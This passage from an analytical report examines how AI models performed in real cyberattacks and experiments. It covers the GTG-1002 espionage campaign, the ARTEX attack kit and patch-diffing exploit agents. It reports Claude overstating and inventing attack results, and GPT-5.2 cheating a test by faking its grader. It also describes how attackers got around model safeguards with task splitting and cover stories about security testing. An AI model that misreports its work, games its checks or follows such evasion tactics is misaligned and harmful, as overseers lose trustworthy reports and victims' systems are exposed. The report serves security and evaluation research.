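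This is evidence against the simplest version of the forecast, in which AI succeeds only where an automatic check exists, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first. Fuzzers had already searched curl for memory errors for years, so there may have been few left to find. Some of the other 67 flaws may still have been quick to check, since a short test can show that a program hangs or sends data to the wrong place. Curl also has thorough documentation and thousands of test cases, which make it easier than in most projects to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. People also chose which reports to send, and the maintainers judged every one, so people did some of the checking that a sanitizer does for memory errors.

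The evidence from real software therefore supports the narrower claim that AI reports of flaws are more reliable when someone has tested them by running the program. It does not show that AI learned to find checkable flaws sooner than other flaws. To show this, researchers would need to know how many flaws of each kind a program contained and how many each successive model found, including models that found none.

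## Reported intrusions carried out largely by AI

Criminals and spies don't publish their success rates, so what outsiders know about AI in real attacks comes mostly from companies that run the models, security firms and the police, each of which sees only part of what happened. By late 2025 these sources were reporting that hackers used AI at nearly every stage of an attack, but they said much less about how well it performed or how fast it was improving.

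### A one-person extortion business

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money by threatening to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords, identified the important machines on each network, and extracted and sorted the stolen records. When antivirus software caught a disguised tool, Claude suggested other disguises. It also wrote the ransom notes and studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, which mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

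According to Anthropic, Claude made some of the strategic decisions, such as which data to take. But the company later wrote that people were still very much directing these operations, and that the intruder got in through remote-access connections that were already compromised.

Claude could check only some of this work. Antivirus software either blocks a file or lets it run, so Claude could soon find out whether a disguise had worked. It had no comparable way to check whether a ransom was well judged. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, so the case shows that Claude can set ransoms but not that it sets them well.

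### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic claimed that AI acted with much more autonomy in the next major case it reported. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors them. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

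The attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude Code. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies. Anthropic describes the division of labour as follows:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the targets |
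| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
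| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. These figures are weak evidence of who did the difficult part, since choosing a target takes a moment but may depend on years of experience. People also built the software that coordinated the copies of Claude, and it is unclear whether the estimate counts that work.

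To confirm that an exploit had worked, the attackers' software waited for the attacked machine to send back a message. Heelan described this kind of automatic check for exploits, and the attackers used it in a real operation.

Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to verify its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A program can test a password by trying it, so Claude either didn't run this check or misreported the result. No such check exists for whether information is secret and valuable, so the verifiability forecast would predict errors there.

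### Doubts about the report

The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Even if he is right about Anthropic's motive, the report could still be true.

A more serious complaint was that nobody else could check the account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attack in their own records. It also didn't answer technical questions from BleepingComputer. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other critics accepted AI had done much of the work but thought Anthropic had played down the humans' role.

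The criticism weakens the 80–90% figure more than it weakens the claim that the campaign took place. Anthropic included details that make its product look less impressive, such as the invented results and the small number of break-ins. It also wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Still, the account depends on one company's report, and that company could see what Claude was doing but had to learn about the victims' networks from that activity and from the victims.

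Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, usually sees attacks from the victim's side. In March 2026 it wrote that AI was not yet the direct cause of breaches in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Mandiant and Anthropic could both be right, since a few break-ins carried out mostly by Claude would be a very small share of a year's breaches. An investigator on the victim's network may also be unable to tell whether a person or a model entered the commands.

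Anthropic reported more such cases in September 2026, saying that in operations from the previous eight months people often supervised the hacking instead of doing it themselves (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and another was an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates (CyberScoop, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

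### From a published fix to an attack

In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person approved each move from testing to attacking. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first case they had seen of attackers using AI to find a flaw and break in through it without that approval. The researchers found the software, exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left open to the internet. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

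The software used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. It continuously compared versions of popular website software from before and after each security fix to work out what had been repaired. Then it wrote an exploit and ran it against sites that still had the old version. The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to a hacked site. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in the settings file was in Russian, but Google has not said who was responsible.

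Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating everything from discovering a flaw to gaining access through it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in. His description of its ability is safer because the stolen data shows only that the operator got in somewhere, and the password-guessing scripts could account for some of those break-ins. Judging how well exploit_agent worked would require knowing how many sites it attacked and how many it got into.

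Comparing patches suits automation partly because there is little code to search. Someone looking for a zero-day may have to read an entire program, but someone looking for an n-day can start from the changed lines and the maker's notes about them. If an update changes ten of a program's 20,000 functions, the model can start with those ten. The update may also contain unrelated changes, and the faulty code may be in a function that the fix didn't touch, but the search is still far smaller.

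The attacker can also use the clear test that Xiao and colleagues used for Firefox, in which an exploit for the repaired flaw should work on the old version and fail on the new one. The attacker can install both versions privately and let the model retry after each failure.

A published fix for website software can make the flaw easier to check as well as easier to find. Many website flaws are logic errors, which are hard to check because someone first has to write down what the software should forbid. Developers often do this when they repair the flaw. If their fix stops customers from opening other people's invoices, for example, an attacker knows to test whether the old version allows it.

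For this reason, exploit_agent only weakly supports the claim that checkability decides what AI masters first. It automated a task with an excellent check, which we would expect if the claim were true, but also if AI simply mastered easy tasks first. The private test also can't show whether an exploit will work on a site with different settings.

Attackers can act quickly even when people remain involved. In late August 2026, they were exploiting two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and compile the list of targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the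 first fully autonomous cyberattack*. In one network, the attacker gained control of the main administrator account within minutes of getting in.

### ARTEX, a free attack kit

Attackers no longer have to build software like GTG-1002's. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that turns a goal written in plain language into tasks for several AI agents. It has no model of its own and connects to other companies' models. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The FBI said that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access.

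The largest figures for organisations targeted with ARTEX count attempted break-ins, whether or not they succeeded. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives both attempts and confirmed break-ins for two campaigns. In one, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about 4%. In the other, attackers who had compromised a cloud backup service tried to enter the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 successes, or about 7%. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the 2,250 figure refers to attempted access, although the Hindustan Times described the compromise as a route into all 2,250.

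Neither percentage measures how good the AI was, because some break-ins probably went unnoticed and an attacker who can easily try thousands of targets doesn't need to choose promising ones. The agents' own reports aren't reliable evidence either. Amazon recorded apparent ARTEX activity on decoy systems but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Claude invented successes in the GTG-1002 campaign, which is a good reason to doubt such claims.

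Google and the FBI both say that these tools are noisy, meaning that they generate traffic investigators can recognise. Google says they currently "trade stealth for velocity". This seems to fit the verifiability forecast, which predicts that AI will learn to exploit systems before it learns to hide. Attackers may also be choosing speed over stealth, because an attacker who finishes in three hours has less need to hide.

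In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The intrusion shows that AI agents can get into a real company's systems without an attacker choosing the victim. But it was a single event under unusual conditions, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Such a rise might be expected if AI is making attackers more capable. Exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The totals appear to include zero-days, in which case the rest must be n-days.

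| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Exploited N-days grew about two and a half times, and exploited zero-days grew by less than half. This fits the idea that AI helps attackers most where a patch narrows the search. But Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI for this work. Google counts the flaws that attackers exploited, and in most cases nobody knows whether they used AI.

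Attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. Defenders found some of the additional flaws using AI. For example, Hacktron's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. AI contributed to those attacks by finding the flaw, even if none of the attackers used AI.

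A zero-day is counted only if somebody notices the attack, so better detection raises the number. The average of eleven a month over eight months (88 in total) also depends heavily on August, which had 22. The other seven months average 9.4, not much above the 2025 level. August's count includes two PaperCut flaws that attackers used together in a single attack.

### What AI added for lower-skilled people

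A controlled experiment avoids many of these problems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without access to AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, which involved working through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

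Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

That is different from showing that AI didn't help. Suppose the trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about half of them completed the chain. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be

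1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. A real benefit of 18 points could easily look like chance in a trial of this size.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to get started, rather than helping them equally throughout. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed to finish.

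Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how useful the models were with their public safeguards on, so its results understate what they could do.

GTG-1002 was attacking companies with Claude at almost the same time as the trial. Its operators were well-resourced professionals who had built software to coordinate many copies of the model, while the trial's participants were less skilled and mostly needed help with the basics, so the two results don't conflict. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also reports that how much attackers get out of AI depends largely on their own skill.

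This may have changed during 2026. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks, and in RAND's later comparison, novices solved hard puzzles by handing them to an agent. The trial is good evidence about how much 2025 models helped people who did the work themselves, but poor evidence about agents that do the work for them.

### Why incidents are a poor measure of ability

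Four things besides the models' ability affect how many AI attacks become public:

reported AI attacks = all attacks × share that use AI × share of those detected × share of those disclosed.

Suppose the number of attacks stays the same while the share using AI rises from 10% to 20% and the share detected rises from 5% to 10%. Reported AI attacks would quadruple even if the models hadn't improved.

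All of these shares probably changed between 2025 and 2026. ARTEX made AI attacks available to people who could not have built the software themselves, so the number of attacks could have grown without any new model. Detection depends on luck and on what each company can observe. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and more careful operators may still be unknown. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 67.3% had used AI to build attack tools. The people Anthropic caught may differ from those it missed. Companies then decide which cases to publish, and many of these companies sell AI models or security services.

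Safeguards make the strongest models look less dangerous in incident reports than in tests. The FBI found that attackers who ran ARTEX mostly used low-cost Chinese models, partly because these showed no visible safeguards when a request mentioned security testing. The incidents therefore often reflect the abilities of cheap, permissive models, while AISI tested the leading models with their safeguards off.

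A well-documented incident can still show that an ability existed by a certain date. By September 2025, a model could do most of the technical steps in some successful break-ins. By autumn 2026, attackers were running a system that went from a published fix to an attack without human approval. But the 14 months between Anthropic's discovery of GTG-1002 and Google's report don't measure how long models took to learn to work without approval. GTG-1002's operators may have kept approvals because spies want to decide which network to enter and what to take, whether or not the model needs help.

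## Repeated attempts with a check, or better models

An automatic check can help AI at hacking during training, by improving the model itself, and during use, by letting someone run an unchanged model many times and keep whatever passes. Wei and Karpathy's forecasts are mainly about training. If hacking results rose after 2024 mostly because people ran models longer and more often, the rise would be weaker evidence of how fast AI learns checkable tasks.

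### What fifty attempts are worth

As in the earlier example of private attempts, if each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore be quite dependable, as long as a reliable check identifies the attempt that worked. Without such a check, the user has 50 answers, of which two or three are right on average. Picking one at random gives the same 5% chance as a single attempt. To do better, someone has to examine the answers, and that work grows with the number of attempts.

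The formula is too optimistic when 5% is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest, which averages to 5%. Fifty checked attempts at each task would solve only about half of them. Real hacking tasks seem to behave more like this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five independent attempts at 2 million tokens each would give a 72% chance of at least one success. One long run isn't the same as 25 fresh ones, but the gap is a reason not to apply the formula to a benchmark average.

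### o3 and the Linux kernel

An experiment from spring 2025 shows how much sorting a user has to do without an automatic check. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw made the kernel use memory it had already released. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and told it to look for errors of that type. o3 had no tools, so it could not run the code to test its ideas.

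Heelan ran the test 100 times with o3. By his count, it found the flaw in 8 runs, wrongly concluded in 66 that there was no flaw, and raised 28 false alarms. These add up to 102, so he may have counted some runs more than once. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

At a success rate of 8%, it takes 36 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and at 3% it takes 99. On these figures, switching from Sonnet 3.7 to o3 helped almost as much as tripling the number of attempts, although the difference between 8 and 3 successes could easily be luck. Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw, so extra attempts may not have helped it at all.

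Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to read 36 reports to find the 8 correct ones. The task was harder when Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. However, another report described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. He wrote in reply to a reader that it wouldn't matter if a model produced 99% nonsense, as long as some mechanism could verify its answers and filter the nonsense out.

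False alarms also make it easy to overlook good answers. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw correctly described the obvious repair, which Heelan himself had proposed, as inadequate. He noticed this only when he reread them after learning of the second flaw. With so many false alarms, he was not sure he would otherwise have read each report carefully enough to spot it.

### Forty exploits for QuickJS

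Eight months later, Heelan published a study in which the models did have a check. The target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. His agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, found a zero-day in it. He then asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for that flaw against various combinations of defences. They produced over 40 working exploits across what he counts as six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two.

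Heelan tested most exploits with network-connection checks like the one described earlier. *Anamnesis*, the study's technical write-up, explains that the agents could run the checking program themselves as they worked. Heelan could also run it on the finished exploit and automatically return any failure to the agent. An agent could therefore learn from each failure, so the check was useful for more than selecting the best of several finished attempts. The formula leaves out this learning because it treats every attempt as a fresh start.

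In one scenario, exploits were not allowed to contain fixed memory addresses. This was harder to check than the other requirements, and Heelan relied on Opus 4.5's judgment instead of a mechanical test. In one run, GPT-5.2 cheated by replacing the software that contacted Opus 4.5 with a fake version that always reported success.

Each agent could normally use 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and each model usually got ten runs per experiment. Most challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, the exploit had to write a line of text to a file although the defences blocked the usual routes, so Heelan raised the limit to 60 million tokens. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, which cost about $50, or $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

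These results are a poor basis for ranking the two models. Opus 4.5 failed one scenario in all ten runs, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time. Heelan never ran it on the hardest scenario, because he saved his budget for the model he thought more likely to succeed. In three of the experiments he stopped testing a model once one of its agents had succeeded, so those experiments give no success rate to put into the formula.

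QuickJS is also an easier target than a browser. Heelan estimates that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex. The agents got past the defences through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not find new ways to break them.

Other differences besides the check could also explain the gap between o3's many false alarms and the 40 working exploits. The models that wrote the exploits were newer, had tools, and were exploiting a known flaw instead of looking for one. Heelan did not run the same agents without the checking program.

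### The same models with and without feedback

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes this comparison, but on five tests from fields other than hacking. The researchers let six models submit answers to each task repeatedly. In one version, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right (or gave it a partial score, on the medical test). In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how many percentage points the models' scores rose after the first submission.

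| Test | Answer saved, no feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on the first two tests, and a large one only on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and so could not get the same information themselves. Feedback may have helped less on TerminalBench because the models could already run commands and see the results.

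Even the results in the "no feedback" column depend on a check. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, so the grading program picked out the right answer afterwards. When they counted only the first or last submission instead, success rates fell on most of the tests. The table therefore shows how much feedback helps a model search, but not the full value of recognising the right answer.

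All of the study's hacking tasks came from earlier tests in which the models were told when they had succeeded, so the study can't show how much that check contributed to AI's hacking results.

### More tokens on a simulated network

For hacking, there is better evidence on token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Models generally got further as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. At that limit, three of the five models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it could not do the remaining steps. Claude Mythos Preview had also stopped improving, but only after completing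 most of the steps.

Token limits can't explain the differences between models on the same budget. NIST reports that within 100 million tokens, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

However, the same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. If DeepSeek could complete the network in 3% of runs, 71 runs would give it an 88% chance of doing so at least once. If it could never complete the network, repeating the run would not help.

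Long runs can also waste money. AISI and Irregular divide the total cost of attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success falls as the budget grows, because few runs succeed on a very small budget. It then rises, because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the task.

Defensive tasks may benefit less from extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success at attacking rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 uses of a tool. Attackers may gain more from repeated, checkable attempts, but the models' defensive scores were also near the maximum by then and had little room to improve.

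### Gains on a fixed budget

The time horizon AISI measured doubled every 4.7 months while the limit stayed at 2.5 million tokens per task. Larger token budgets therefore cannot explain the growth, and the newer models must have achieved more within the same limit.

They could have done so by making better attempts or by fitting more attempts into the budget. Suppose an attempt takes 250,000 tokens and succeeds 5% of the time. If the budget allows ten attempts, at least one succeeds 40% of the time. A new model that needs half as many tokens per attempt can make twenty, which raises the overall success rate to 64%. A new model that still makes ten attempts, but succeeds at each 10% of the time, reaches 65%. The tester could hardly tell from the score alone which improvement had occurred. Both come from the model, since the tester has changed nothing.

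*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found both kinds of progress on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, though with a limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens. Most of the improvement across the study's tests came from solving new tasks and from greater consistency. Among the hacking tasks, these gains were largest on the hardest ones.

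Newer models also benefit more from a larger token budget. AISI found that until late 2025, extra tokens rarely improved results much, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 kept improving with 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raised their success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

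The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the token budget. For models released over the year to mid-2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months on the smaller budget, it would double every 2.9 months on the larger one. Long tasks account for much of the difference. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, but millions for one that takes an hour, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

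### Why the credit cannot be divided exactly

Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, the share of progress due to larger token budgets depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the budget first. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens. For the leading models of mid-2026, it estimated roughly 2 hours at that budget and 14 hours at 50 million. It did not publish a figure for Sonnet 4.5 at the larger budget, so the 48 minutes in this table is invented.

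| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 minutes | 48 minutes (invented) |
| Leading models, mid-2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours |

From the top left to the bottom right, the horizon grows about 52-fold. If the model changes first, the better model multiplies the horizon by 7.5 and the larger budget then multiplies it by 7. If the budget rises first, the factors are 3 for the budget and 17.5 for the model. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because part of the gain comes from having a better model and a larger budget together.

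The real figures are also rough. The 2-hour horizon is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding in May that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. The two analyses may have estimated the horizon differently.

Even a perfect comparison at equal budgets would not show why one model was better than another. Successive models can differ in size, training data, training method and how long they reason before acting, and their makers rarely publish enough to separate these causes. The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects results, and AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

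Repeated attempts can also lead to better models, because a developer can save the attempts that passed a check and train the next model on them. A gain that seemed to come from repeated attempts one year can then appear as a better model the next.

A developer could separate the effects of training and repeated attempts by extending the test suggested earlier, in which one copy of a model trains against automatic checks and another trains for equally long without them. (Whether the checked training should use hacking or ordinary programming is a separate question.) Both copies would then attempt the same new flaws with the same scaffold, at several token limits, with and without a check. If the first copy did better even on single attempts without a check, the improvement would be due to training. If the second copy caught up once both could make fifty checked attempts, repeated attempts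 could also achieve much of what training had.

Outsiders could at least test how much a check helps a model in use. They could give a current model the same code twice, once with the tools to run it and once with only the text to read, as o3 had. On capture-the-flag tasks, simply not telling the model whether its answer was right would be less informative, because a model that finds a flag can usually recognise it.

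## General coding training or training on hacking

Newer models became better at hacking even on a fixed token budget, so much of the improvement must come from how developers built and trained them. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's hacking in two ways. They can give the model hacking tasks, such as recovering a planted secret, and reward each success. Or they can reward it for writing ordinary programs that pass their tests, which can also improve its hacking because writing an exploit is programming.

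If developers trained models on hacking, the ease of checking a hack contributed directly to the growth in hacking ability that Wei and Karpathy's argument implies. If they trained models only on programming, the growth came from the ease of checking code, and models would have improved at hacking even if no program could check an exploit.

The type of training also affects which skills should have grown. Practice on hacking tasks should help most with similar tasks, such as finding memory errors that a sanitizer reports. Practice on programming should also help with finding logic errors, which requires understanding what the code is meant to do. A company that wanted a model to program well without being good at hacking could leave out the hacking tasks, but this would achieve little if the hacking skill came from programming practice.

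### What the developers say

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at fixing flaws.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which goes further than Anthropic's own statement. That statement would still be true if Anthropic had included some security puzzles among many programming tasks without aiming for a model that writes browser exploits. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer its account, since deliberately training a model to attack software would be harder to defend.

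OpenAI gave a similar explanation in December 2025, writing in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that general improvements in its models "translate to capability jumps" in fields such as cybersecurity. Seven weeks later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it called the new model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This implies that the earlier models improved without that training, though they may have practised other security tasks.

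The two kinds of training also overlap. According to the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on software engineering tasks that included code review. Reviewers look for mistakes in code, and some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities.

Some companies do obtain hacking tasks for training. Brumley says he supplies partner companies with up to 10,000 reinforcement learning environments a month. He builds them from newly discovered flaws in open-source software, so that a model is less likely to know the answer already. He doesn't name the companies or claim full credit for the models' progress.

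Anthropic and OpenAI keep their full training mixtures secret, so outsiders can't check either company's account. The Chinese company Xiaomi has disclosed more. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run that mixed programming, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the training program filtered out tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Training the larger of two models this way cost $2.6 million. That model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and also rose on Xiaomi's own hacking test. Because the run included both programming and hacking tasks, the results don't show how much of the hacking gain came from the hacking tasks.

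### Open models trained on security tasks

Smaller experiments show more clearly what security training can do. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues turned 658 capture-the-flag puzzles from a university archive into environments where a model can run commands. They had two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the puzzles, and gave them hints from published solutions for some. Together, the models solved 274.

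The researchers kept at most two solutions per puzzle, so that easy puzzles would not dominate, and discarded solutions that were too long. This left 486 step-by-step records of a model finding the flag. They trained three smaller Qwen3 models to imitate these records, then tested them on Cybench and two other sets of puzzles. They had removed three puzzles from the training collection because the tests included them. Scores rose by up to 9.9 percentage points. The largest of the three models solved 31.9% of the test puzzles on a single attempt.

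The skill therefore carried over to new puzzles, although these were the same general kind of task. The experiment used the check only to select good examples, not for reinforcement learning. The best trained model ended up at about the level of DeepSeek-V3, one of the models it had imitated. This shows that a small model can learn hacking from a larger one, but not that such training would enable a leading model to do what no model could do before. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, could already solve some of the puzzles before this training.

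Imitating examples can help a model even when nobody has checked them. Zhuo and colleagues mention earlier work that narrowed the gap between open and closed models by training on thousands of synthetic records that nobody had confirmed by running the software. Their own project needed only 486 checked records. This suggests that checked examples are more useful, but a fair test would compare equal numbers of each.

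*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) argues that training a model to imitate a teacher narrows the gap between them more in style than in ability. A model that only imitates never learns to recover from situations the teacher avoided. The researchers therefore add a second stage, in which the model tries to gain administrator rights on Linux machines and earns its main reward only when a program verifies that it has them. This stage uses reinforcement learning on a hacking task with a strong check, like the earlier experiment on code-breaking puzzles.

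The same kind of training can fail when the check is weaker. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) trained a model to judge whether code was vulnerable and tested it on pairs of flawed and repaired versions. When the reward depended only on correct verdicts, the model judged both versions correctly in 27.7% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It had drifted towards calling everything vulnerable. When the reward also depended on naming the right type of flaw and citing evidence that a program could find in the code, the figure rose to 37.8%.

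A model that guesses a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time, so training often rewards attempts that involved no real analysis. Wei warns about this kind of noise, and it is a reason to expect less from training on "identifying vulnerabilities" than from training on exploits, unless the model has to prove each flaw by triggering it.

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small open model on a cleaned-up collection of published exploits improved the quality of its exploits by over 42.5%. Another language model graded the exploits against a list of criteria, and an exploit can look good without working, so this result is weaker evidence of hacking skill than a recovered flag.

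Even a clear gain on hacking tests may come from general skills rather than the hacking content of the training. The models also practised running commands, reading error messages and trying another approach, which ordinary programming tasks teach as well. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one copy of a model on hacking and another on an equal amount of programming. Xiaomi has made this easier to try by releasing its training software, a small model and a set of checkable tasks from several fields.

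### Programming models tested on hacking

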